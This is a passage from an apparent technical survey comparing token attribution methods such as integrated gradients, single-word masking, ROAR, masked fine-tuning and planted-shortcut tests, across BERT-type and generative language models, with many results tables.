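No one seems to have published a rerun of Enguehard's comparison or a study that adds single-word masking to it. Sinha Roy and Kundu reran integrated gradients and discretized integrated gradients (DIG) on the same three sets of reviews, but not SIG. For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes with padding, Enguehard reports a comprehensiveness of 0.201 for integrated gradients and 0.267 for DIG, whereas Sinha Roy and Kundu report 0.250 and 0.233, which reverses the order. The samples and settings were not identical, but apart from BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, every lead in comprehensiveness that SIG has with the mask baseline is smaller than this change in the gap between integrated gradients and DIG.

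*Noiser* (2025) proposes an attribution method for large language models and compares methods including SIG, integrated gradients from a zero baseline, and occlusion. If SIG and occlusion used the same replacement for a word, their scores would differ only by integration error, so a large difference would suggest that the replacements differed or that SIG used too few steps.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also uses the abbreviation SIG, but for a different method from the one that gives each word its own path. The newer method applies singular value decomposition to the difference between the input and the baseline, and adds the largest components first. It is meant mainly for images. On SST2 and IMDB, with 500 examples per setting, adding the components in strict order did worse than ordinary integrated gradients in three of four settings,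 the exception being BERT-large on IMDB. A nearly straight path gave results close to those of integrated gradients in all four. For BERT-base on IMDB, integrated gradients scored 0.228, the nearly straight path 0.223 and strict ordering 0.159, on a metric where higher is better.

The missing experiment would be easy to run, since masking every word in the SST2 test sentences should take under a minute per model. Repeating it with the mask, padding and zero baselines, and ranking the words by both signed and absolute score, would separate several of the causes that are now confounded.

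## Whether masking tests measure faithfulness

Most of the evidence so far comes from erasure metrics, and there are two objections to them. First, a text with many words removed is out of distribution, so the model's output may change simply because the text is strange. Second, a test that removes words favors methods that score words by removing them, which would give single-word masking and SIG an unfair advantage over integrated gradients.

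### Strange inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how much accuracy a model can lose because masked inputs are unfamiliar. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant value, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, so the original classifier must have failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

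Language models have the same weakness, because an erasure test may mask far more of a text than the roughly 15% masked in BERT's training. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues gave fully masked texts to RoBERTa models that they had fine-tuned in the usual way. The models did worse than if they had always predicted the most common class, which is what a model should do when every word is masked.

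There is no reason to expect the strangeness of masked text to affect every method's results equally, so comparisons between methods may not be valid. If a classifier is sensitive to grammar, as in Harbecke and Alt's argument against deletion, masking "is" might lower the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.70. An erasure test would then give a higher score to any method that ranks "is" near the top, although the word expresses no opinion of the film.

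### Does "relied on" just mean removal?

In this example, single-word masking gives "is" a score of 0.20, and the erasure test confirms the score because both run the classifier on the same broken sentence. A method that gave "is" a low score would look less faithful. Masking's advantage is greatest when the test removes only one word, as in the agency experiments on very short texts, but some of it probably remains when the test removes more.

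Defenders of masking tests usually define a model's reliance on a word by the effect of removing it. Madsen and colleagues adopt such a definition, under which masking important tokens should lower the model's performance more than masking random tokens. On this view, single-word masking does well because it measures reliance directly, so its advantage is fair.

I think the reply works for one word in an otherwise intact text, provided the model handles the gap sensibly, but not much beyond that. For redundant words such as "superb" and "brilliant", the definition implies that the model relied on the pair, but it doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them, which is the purpose of word scores. The definition also doesn't specify what should replace a removed word, or whether to close the gap instead. It doesn't resolve the objection about strange inputs either, because a masking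 score and an erasure test can share the same error.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They use an attribution method to score the parts of every input in the training and test sets, replace the highest-scoring parts with a constant, and train a new model on the modified training set. The more the new model's accuracy falls, the better the method did. They use random scores as a baseline.

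When models were retrained after pixels were removed, integrated gradients (with a black baseline and 25 steps) and two other gradient methods did worse than random scores on three image datasets at every level of removal. All three methods had seemed to work when the models were not retrained.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five models on each, for a total of 2,700. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels with three repetitions, which takes 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, the largest dataset Hooker and colleagues used.

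Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text by replacing the top-scoring tokens with mask tokens. Their version, Recursive ROAR, also handles repeated evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a method may correctly rank "great" first, but a model retrained without "great" can use "liked" instead, so its accuracy hardly falls. Recursive ROAR masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores with it, and repeats the process with another 10%. "Liked" should then get a high score in the second round.

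The result is summarized as an area. A score of 100 means that performance drops at once to its level with everything masked, and 0 means that the method does no better than random masking. The table compares the plain gradient (its L2 norm) with integrated gradients, computed with a zero baseline and 50 steps. In SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The bAbI tasks are artificial stories with questions that depend on one, two or three sentences.

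| Dataset | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: IG | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 26.1 | 32.9 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| IMDB | 25.4 | 35.1 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| SNLI | 50.7 | 56.7 | 18.7 | −13.9 |
| Anemia (medical records) | 18.2 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes (medical records) | 57.9 | 26.1 | 57.4 | 11.4 |
| bAbI-1 | 64.2 | 48.2 | 66.1 | 59.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8 | 42.0 | 66.3 | 34.6 |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0 | −27.9 | 73.0 | 25.9 |

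Integrated gradients does better on film reviews and worse on every bAbI task. Some margins of error are wide, especially for the medical records and bAbI-3, but the pattern supports the paper's conclusion that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. The experiments did not include single-word masking.

### What retraining measures

Retraining solves the problem of masked inputs being unfamiliar to the model, but the retrained model is not the one the scores explain. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates an architecture rather than a particular trained model. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as an indicator of how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset.

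Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an artificial example in which only four of 16 features carry information about the label. Without retraining, removing the features in an order that put these four last still lowered accuracy quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until the other 12 features were gone. But all 16 features share one source of noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 uninformative ones to estimate that noise and subtract it. The original model therefore did rely on those 12, and the early fall in accuracy correctly reflected this.

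*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a ranking can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. In the paper's example, the label copies the first of two coin flips. If a ranking always puts the first flip on top, removing that flip leaves a retrained model with no information about the label, so the ranking gets a perfect score no matter what the original model did.

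The same effect appeared in real image data. Blurring the attribution scores, which requires no access to the model, improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blur and in 74 with another. Blurring makes the removed pixels form larger patches, which destroy more of the picture's information. Accuracy on bird photographs was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same size. Methods that remove whole phrases might have a similar advantage in text, though nobody seems to have tested this.

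Retraining can also leak the label. The scores explain the correct class, so "bad" may be masked in negative reviews but not in positive ones. A retrained model can then learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive, and its accuracy may rise as more words are masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

### Training the model to handle masks

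Masked fine-tuning, the method in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoids retraining by fine-tuning the model on masked texts before the test. The procedure leaves half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, it draws a masking rate between 0 and 100% and masks each token with that probability. The resulting model can classify both complete texts and texts with any share of their words masked, so the test evaluates the same model that makes the predictions.

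Madsen and colleagues applied this to 16 datasets, including film reviews, medical records, grammar judgments and question answering. Average performance on intact texts did not fall, but training needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger RoBERTa model also sometimes failed to learn bAbI-2 and bAbI-3.

Their statistical check tests for unusual activity inside the model. For each dimension of each layer, it takes the highest value across a text's tokens and compares it with the corresponding values for randomly masked validation texts. It then combines the thousands of comparisons into one p-value for the whole masked test set. A p-value below 0.05 is evidence that some texts are out-of-distribution. The few failures after masked fine-tuning include bAbI-2 with every token masked. Passing the check doesn't prove that the texts are in-distribution.

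The faithfulness test works like Recursive ROAR, but without retraining the model. It masks the 10% of tokens that the method ranks highest, recomputes the token scores on the partly masked text, masks another 10%, and repeats this until every token is masked. The result is the area between the performance curve for random masking and the curve for the method. On SST2, an area of 51.6 means that accuracy is on average 51.6 percentage points lower than with random masking. The table gives the areas for RoBERTa-base.

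| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Single-word masking, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Single-word masking, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 12.2 | 28.5 |

With signed ranking, single-word masking beats integrated gradients on 15 of the 16 datasets, and the two methods practically tie on bAbI-2. With absolute ranking, the results are mixed. Integrated gradients is slightly ahead on all three bAbI tasks and on both sets of medical records.

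Results differ more between signed and absolute ranking than between methods. On SST2, a ranking that removed all the evidence at once would have an area of only about 30. Signed masking exceeds this because it first removes the words that support the correct class and leaves those that oppose it, which pushes the classifier toward the wrong answer. Absolute ranking removes both kinds of word together.

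Several details of the test may favor masking. Integrated gradients took 20 steps from a zero baseline. Unlike an ordinary classifier, this model had learned to process fully masked texts, so a mask baseline might have narrowed the gap. Model size also affects the gap. With RoBERTa-large on SST2, the signed scores are 49.4 for masking and 40.1 for integrated gradients, a gap about half as large as with RoBERTa-base.

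Rescoring the text after each round also helps masking handle repeated evidence. Once "superb" is masked, "brilliant" gets full credit in the next round. People who use attribution usually score the text only once, while it is intact, and both words could still score zero.

### Searching for the best order

Beam search, which Madsen and colleagues take from Zhou and Shah, looks directly for the masking order that damages the prediction fastest. It masks each token alone and keeps the ten most damaging choices. It then adds every possible second token to each of these, keeps the ten most damaging combinations, and continues until the whole text is masked.

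This can find redundant words that single-word masking misses. In the earlier example, "superb" and "brilliant" are interchangeable and "catchy" has a small effect of its own. The output is $0.6(x + y - xy) + 0.2z$, which equals 0.8 for the full text.

| Order of masking | Output after one word | After two | After three | Sum of the drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "catchy", "superb", "brilliant" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
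| "superb", "brilliant", "catchy" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |

Single-word masking ranks "catchy" first because it is the only word that has an effect when masked alone. A beam search that keeps all three words as options for the first mask finds the second ordering, which reduces the model's score more overall.

The number of forward passes in beam search grows with the square of the text's length. For 25 tokens and a beam of ten, the upper limit is about 6,250 passes, compared with 26 for single-word masking. On bAbI-2 with RoBERTa-base, beam search took almost 21 hours and single-word masking took 39 minutes. Madsen and colleagues could not run beam search on the four datasets with the longest texts. Because the search is approximate, it sometimes does worse than single-word masking. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, it scored 21.2 and single-word masking scored 26.3.

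The circularity is clearest in beam search, which optimizes nearly the same quantity that the test measures, so a high score mainly shows that the search worked. Single-word masking has a weaker form of the same advantage. Madsen and colleagues expected masking methods to do best because these methods use the model's training with masks. That training answers the objection that masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model, but the test is still circular because masking produces both the scores and the standard for judging them. Readers who accept the removal definition can accept the results as they stand, but only for models trained with masks.

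### Planting a known answer

To avoid the circularity, a test needs to know which words matter without removing any. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, arrange this by planting artificial tokens that determine the label. They copy texts from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, set each label according to a rule, and add the copies to the training data, which makes it 20% larger. They used three rules:

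- **Single token:** the token "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third token, "contoken", is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and the one that comes first gives the class.

Under the last two rules, no single token predicts the label by itself. To make sure the models learned this, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single planted tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels.

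On test texts that all contain a shortcut, models trained with the planted data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were at chance. These results confirm that the models trained with the planted data use the rule, so a faithful method should rank the planted tokens highest. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that are planted, counting only the top token if the rule involves one token and the top two if it involves two.

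Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM on SST2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. They ran integrated gradients in eight main settings, combining a zero or mask baseline, 100 or 1,000 steps, and logits or probabilities as the output. The LSTM has no mask token, so they used the unknown-word token instead. The table shows precision averaged over the three datasets, with 100 steps for integrated gradients and 3,000 altered copies of each text for LIME.

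| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| IG, zero, logits | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| IG, zero, probabilities | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| IG, mask, logits | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
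| IG, mask, probabilities | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Using 1,000 steps made almost no difference, except for BERT with the mask baseline, probabilities and the context rule, where the average rose from 0.33 to 0.41. The best method depends on the model. The plain gradient is nearly perfect for BERT but the weakest method for the LSTM, where integrated gradients and LIME do about equally well. For BERT, LIME clearly beats every version of integrated gradients.

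The results for BERT with a zero baseline are suspicious, because all four settings match gradient times input. Switching from logits to probabilities normally changes how much each point on the path counts. If it changed nothing here, the output was probably almost constant along the path. BERT's rescaling of its input vectors could explain this. If the experiments shrank the whole vector, word and position together, the rescaling would have undone the shrinking at every step, and nearly all the change in output would have occurred before the first step. The zero-baseline results would then be due to a fault in that setup, but this would not explain why integrated gradients also performs worse than LIME with the mask baseline.

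LIME's results are also relevant to the problem of strange inputs. For BERT on SST2 with the context rule, precision was 0.88 when LIME replaced words with the unknown-word token and 0.62 when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning included unknown-word tokens but no mask tokens.

### Combined and repeated evidence

Bastings and colleagues did not test single-word masking, and LIME is an imperfect substitute because it masks many words at once. But we can predict from the rules where masking should succeed or fail. The context and pair rules resemble the product $xy$, since both planted tokens have to be present. Masking either one disables the rule, so both should get high scores. This counts the combination's effect twice, once for each token, but that does no harm in a test that only checks the ranking.

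A planted token's score also depends on the rest of the review. Suppose the planted tokens indicate "positive" and the model would give the review a 0.05 probability of being positive without them. Masking one token then lowers the probability from almost 1 to 0.05, so the token scores about 0.95. If the review itself is full of praise, the probability might fall only to 0.95, for a score of about 0.05. The rule and the review are then redundant evidence, as in $x + y - xy$, and masking could miss the planted tokens. Since Bastings and colleagues chose the labels at random, the rule and the review should agree in about half of the film reviews.

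Whether such a miss is a mistake depends on what "relied on" means. By the removal definition, the model hardly relied on the planted tokens, because its prediction would have been the same without them, but the planted test counts them as the correct answer. Bastings and colleagues also ran a version in which the shortcut always contradicted the review's original label and got very similar results, so whether the shortcut agreed with the review made little difference to the methods they tested. It may matter more for single-word masking, which leaves the review's own evidence in place when it masks a planted token. Planting two tokens that can each determine the label alone would test this directly.

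Many of the errors on two-token rules come from ranking one token near the top and the other far down. For BERT on IMDB with the context rule, a reader must check the 110 highest-ranked tokens on average to find both with integrated gradients (mask baseline, logits, 100 steps), compared with 97 for LIME and two for the plain gradient.

The planted test also has limits. Each result comes from a single trained model, and made-up tokens with a perfect link to the label are easier to detect than the weak, overlapping clues in real reviews. Madsen and colleagues, in their work on retraining, consider such tests the most valid of the alternatives they reviewed, but they point out that a model may behave very differently on texts without a shortcut.

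The plain gradient may do so well here and so poorly on SST2 after masked fine-tuning, where its area was 12.2, because its L2 norm discards the sign. The sign is needed to push a classifier toward the wrong answer but not to find a planted shortcut.

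## Attribution in generative language models

A generative model such as Llama 3.1 writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the answer so far. Predicting the next token is a classification over the vocabulary, so the methods for classifiers still apply. They are harder to apply, however, because prompts can run to thousands of tokens, every token of the answer has its own set of scores, and most of these models have no mask token. Many models are available only through a company's interface, which provides no gradients.

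### One row of scores for each output token

For a 500-word prompt and a 100-token answer, the full set of scores is a table with 100 rows and 500 columns. Single-word masking fills this table one column at a time by masking one prompt word, running the model once on the prompt followed by the original answer, and recording the log-probabilities of all 100 answer tokens. The whole table takes 501 forward passes, one for each masked word and one for the unmasked prompt.

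Integrated gradients fills the table one row at a time, because each backward pass starts from a single output. With 50 steps, it takes 50 forward passes and 5,000 backward passes, about ten times as much computation as masking. If only the answer as a whole matters, integrated gradients takes less computation than masking. The answer's log-probability is a single output, so integrated gradients needs 50 gradient evaluations, equivalent to 100 to 150 forward passes, while masking still needs 501. The break-even lengths for classifiers therefore apply only when there is one output to explain.

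### What the methods need from the model

Gradient methods need the model's weights. Masking, LIME and KernelSHAP need only output probabilities, specifically the log-probability of the original answer after each change to the prompt. The interface therefore has to score a given text, not just generate a new one. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that these log-probabilities are easy to get when a model runs locally rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

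Some interfaces return only text. For these, MExGen, the framework introduced in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), changes the prompt, lets the model write a new answer, and measures how similar it is to the original one. In the paper's example, a model reads a short biography of Beyoncé and answers that she "was born and raised in Houston". Without the sentence about Houston, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, and the similarity falls from 1 to 0.01. Without the words "and raised", it replies "She was born in Houston", and the similarity falls to 0.4, although the question was only where she was born. A score based on similarity therefore reflects an answer's wording as well as its content.

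With this kind of access, each test also takes more computing time. Scoring an existing 100-token answer takes one forward pass, but generating a new one takes about 100 sequential steps.

Except in diffusion models trained with masks, something other than a mask token has to replace the missing word. MExGen simply deletes it. Enguehard suggests padding for next-token models, so each word's path in SIG would start from the padding embedding, but tested SIG only on BERT-type models. SIG's exact scores would again equal those from single-word masking, here with padding as the replacement. (The attention mask would have to leave the padding visible. Otherwise no information could leave that position, and every word would score zero.)

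### Plausible words as substitutes

ReAGent, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, replaces a random selection of the context tokens with words that RoBERTa predicts, rather than with placeholders. It uses the resulting change in the next token's probability to adjust the scores of the replaced tokens. It repeats this with other random selections until a few top-scoring tokens are enough to preserve the prediction. ReAGent needs only output probabilities from the model it explains, but it also has to run RoBERTa.

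Shilpika and colleagues take the substitutes from the model itself. For a prompt $x$ and a response $r$, the score of token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(r \mid x)}{\sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, p(r \mid x_{\setminus i}, w)}$$

The denominator is the probability of the response when token $i$ is unknown, averaged over every token $w$ that could fill the gap. Harbecke and Alt's OLM uses the same kind of average, but takes a difference of probabilities instead of a ratio.

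A next-token model does not directly give $p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$, because it predicts each token only from the text to its left. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the probability of $w$ given the left-hand text, multiplied by the probability of the right-hand text given both the left-hand text and $w$. The model can compute both factors.

Suppose only two tokens fit the gap, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and that the response has a probability of 0.4 with the first and 0.1 with the second. The weighted average of the response's probability is 0.31. If the prompt contains the first token, its score is log(0.4/0.31), or 0.25. If it contains the second, the score is −1.13, which is negative because the response is more likely with the other token.

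Negative scores can help repair a prompt. One test prompt begins with the word "Passage", followed by two sentences about the Cassini space probe and a question about its launch date. Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled answer that digressed into grammar. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's preferred substitute was the ending of "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the model answered more coherently.

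The drawback is the amount of computation. The sum covers the entire vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, and each candidate needs its own forward pass. A 40-token prompt would take around two million passes, compared with 41 for masking. For future work, Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most likely tokens.

The paper compared its new score with occlusion, LIME, ReAGent, gradient times input and GradientSHAP on six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. On tests that included comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the new score did better than the other methods or came close in most cases. But the comparison used only seven prompts, which is too few to rank the methods, and did not include integrated gradients.

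### Running times on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* reports attribution running times on IMDB film reviews. The model answers with the single word "Positive" or "Negative", so each review needs only one row of scores.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B (seconds per review) | Mistral-7B (seconds per review) |
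|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

Value zeroing resembles masking but works inside the model. In an attention layer, each token passes on information as a value vector. The method sets one token's value vector to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much the model's representations change. Like masking, it must repeat this for every token.

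The experiments did not include single-word masking, but its computing time can be roughly estimated. The reviews seem to have averaged about 160 tokens, so masking would take about 160 forward passes per review, while 16 gradient evaluations are equivalent to 32 to 48 forward passes. On Llama, masking would then take perhaps 20 to 30 seconds per review, or less with key-value caching.

The number of steps for integrated gradients was a compromise between stable scores and GPU memory use. ReAGent also ran with reduced settings, including at most 32 rounds of probing, which shortened its running time and may have worsened its results.

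### Comparing methods at equal amounts of text

The paper's main subject is a flaw in two earlier measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, the soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Instead of removing a fixed share of the words, these measures treat each score as a probability. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding with a probability of 80%, and otherwise a zero vector replaces it. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after this change, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every token is zero. Then

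$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

For Soft-NC, a token with a score of 0.8 disappears with a probability of 80%. Higher values are better for both measures.

Soft-NS favors methods that give higher scores overall, because they keep more of the text. On the IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept an average of 80 tokens, integrated gradients 18 and value zeroing 8. Random scores reached a better Soft-NS (0.132) than integrated gradients (0.089) and value zeroing (0.032) only because the model received more text.

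To correct this, the paper raises all of a method's scores to a common power $\alpha$, chosen so that the resulting scores average a target $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.29. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.45, and their ranking stays the same. The paper repeats the measurement for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

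The table gives these areas, averaged over two sets of film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about stories, and biographies that the model continues. The columns for the smaller models combine Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Soft-NS, smaller models | Soft-NC, smaller models | Soft-NS, Llama-3.1-70B | Soft-NC, Llama-3.1-70B |
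|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Plain gradient | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gradient times input | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| ReAGent | 0.44 | 0.63 | not tested | not tested |
| Value zeroing | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

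On Soft-NS, almost all the methods beat random scores by about the same margin. On Soft-NC, they barely differ from random, and for the 70-billion-parameter model, integrated gradients is slightly worse than random (0.366 against 0.377). These small differences make the extra computation for integrated gradients or value zeroing hard to justify.

Grad-ELLM's lead on Soft-NC is also less reliable than it appears. Scores can exceed 1 when removing some tokens changes the output more than removing all of them, and for one of the smaller models they range from 1.56 to 2.40 on BoolQ. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 on that model, slightly below attention and value zeroing, which both average 0.57.

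With the largest model, integrated gradients has the highest Soft-NS of any method on film reviews, scoring 0.745 on IMDB and 0.684 on SST2, compared with 0.721 and 0.643 for value zeroing. But on the questions about stories, it has the lowest Soft-NS of all the real methods, 0.572.

The paper also runs a test with the attention weights frozen at their values for the original text, so that removing tokens does not change them. In this test, integrated gradients has a slightly lower average than gradient times input on both measures for both smaller models.

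### Film reviews and factual questions

An appendix to the same paper comes closest to a direct comparison of masking and integrated gradients on models of this size. The deletion test removes tokens in order of their scores, 5% at a time, and records how often the predicted label changes. The insertion test adds them back in the same order. Higher values are better for deletion, because removing important words should change the label early, while lower values are better for insertion.

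| Dataset and model | Deletion: IG | Deletion: value zeroing | Deletion: random | Insertion: IG | Insertion: value zeroing | Insertion: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Llama | 0.169 | 0.262 | 0.177 | 0.128 | 0.083 | 0.172 |
| IMDB, Mistral | 0.173 | 0.242 | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0.097 | 0.185 |
| SST2, Llama | 0.282 | 0.346 | 0.287 | 0.217 | 0.175 | 0.258 |
| SST2, Mistral | 0.301 | 0.349 | 0.290 | 0.207 | 0.190 | 0.265 |
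| BoolQ, Llama | 0.285 | 0.249 | 0.229 | 0.114 | 0.190 | 0.209 |
| BoolQ, Mistral | 0.281 | 0.258 | 0.234 | 0.131 | 0.197 | 0.223 |

Value zeroing wins all eight comparisons on film reviews, and integrated gradients wins all four on BoolQ. The pattern is the same for both models and both tests, so it is unlikely to be noise. Rankings based only on film reviews, as most are for BERT-type models, may therefore not hold for other tasks.

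Like other erasure tests, these may favor methods that resemble them, and value zeroing is closer to what the tests do than integrated gradients is. That would not explain why value zeroing loses on BoolQ. Integrated gradients does worse than random scores in three of the deletion tests on film reviews, possibly because it used only 16 steps to approximate the integral.

### Scores from one backward pass

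*Jacobian Scopes* argues that a single gradient at the real text is better than integration. Its three scores are L2 norms of gradients, and they differ in what they explain. Semantic Scope uses the logit of one chosen token. Temperature Scope uses the length of the model's final internal vector, which controls how confident the prediction is. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to that vector would most alter the next-token probabilities, so it doesn't need a chosen target token.

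Each takes one forward and one backward pass. On an Nvidia RTX A4000, the forward pass for one example took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass only 0.027, because the software did not compute gradients for the weights. Integrated gradients with 20 steps takes about 20 times as much computation.

The paper traces the poor performance of integrated gradients to attention sinks: generative models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens, whatever they are. Near the all-zero baseline, the model has no text to work with, and the gradients are large and fall almost entirely on those early tokens, so they dominate the sum. In one example, LLaMA-3.2 1B predicts the word "liberal" for a person connected with Columbia. Semantic Scope singles out "Columbia", but the integrated version gives so much weight to the start of the text that "Columbia" no longer stands out.

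The quantitative test replaces the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measures the change in the log-probability of the correct next token, where more negative values are better. It covers 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where the last word depends on distant clues, and 1,000 German sentences with English translations.

| Model | LAMBADA: IG | LAMBADA: gradient times input | LAMBADA: Fisher Scope | Translation: IG | Translation: gradient times input | Translation: Fisher Scope |
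|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.32 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.17 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.77 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.41 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.67 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.81 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.20 |

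Fisher Scope beats integrated gradients in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception is translation with Gemma-3 4B, where integrated gradients does best of all the methods tested.

These results depend partly on how the test removes tokens. When the paper repeated the test with padding tokens instead of zero vectors, the large deficit of integrated gradients disappeared for Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA (−0.81 against −0.80 for both gradient times input and Fisher Scope). Integrated gradients also lost its lead with Gemma-3 4B (−0.42 against −0.46 for Fisher Scope). With LLaMA-3.2 3B, it still did worse on LAMBADA, scoring −0.77 against −1.32 for gradient times input.

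The comparison also uses an unusual version of integrated gradients that takes the L2 norm over a token's dimensions instead of the signed sum. Signed ranking did much better in the tests on RoBERTa after masked fine-tuning, so a signed version might have done better here too.

### Better results for integrated gradients

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) also uses one forward and one backward pass, but changes the rules of the backward pass. The method, LTP, starts from the vector that the model multiplies by its final state to get the correct token's logit, and carries it back through the layers. At each layer, LTP splits the vector between paths that carry content and paths that control where content goes, such as the attention weights. A token's score is the product of its embedding and the vector that reaches its position.

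The faithfulness test replaces the top-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measures how much of the correct answer's probability remains. It then repeats the measurement with only the top-scoring tokens kept. The result is the second measurement minus the first, averaged over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better. Known 1000 consists of factual statements to complete, and SQuAD consists of questions whose answers are in a passage.

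| Model | Dataset | Random | Gradient times input | IG | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Known 1000 | 8.56 | 8.69 | 14.57 | 28.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SQuAD | 1.75 | 29.15 | 61.61 | 74.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IMDB | 1.49 | 1.69 | 11.12 | 30.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | Known 1000 | 7.47 | 9.00 | 13.72 | 28.81 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 1.30 | 2.43 | 16.21 | 32.35 |
| Llama-2-7B | IMDB | −1.18 | −18.54 | 15.89 | 26.32 |
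| Mistral-7B | Known 1000 | 6.71 | 11.87 | 28.42 | 36.07 |
| Mistral-7B | SQuAD | 0.05 | 4.79 | 47.31 | 62.91 |
| Qwen3-4B | Known 1000 | 8.12 | 7.41 | 8.63 | 15.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | SQuAD | 1.11 | 1.17 | 8.60 | 81.93 |
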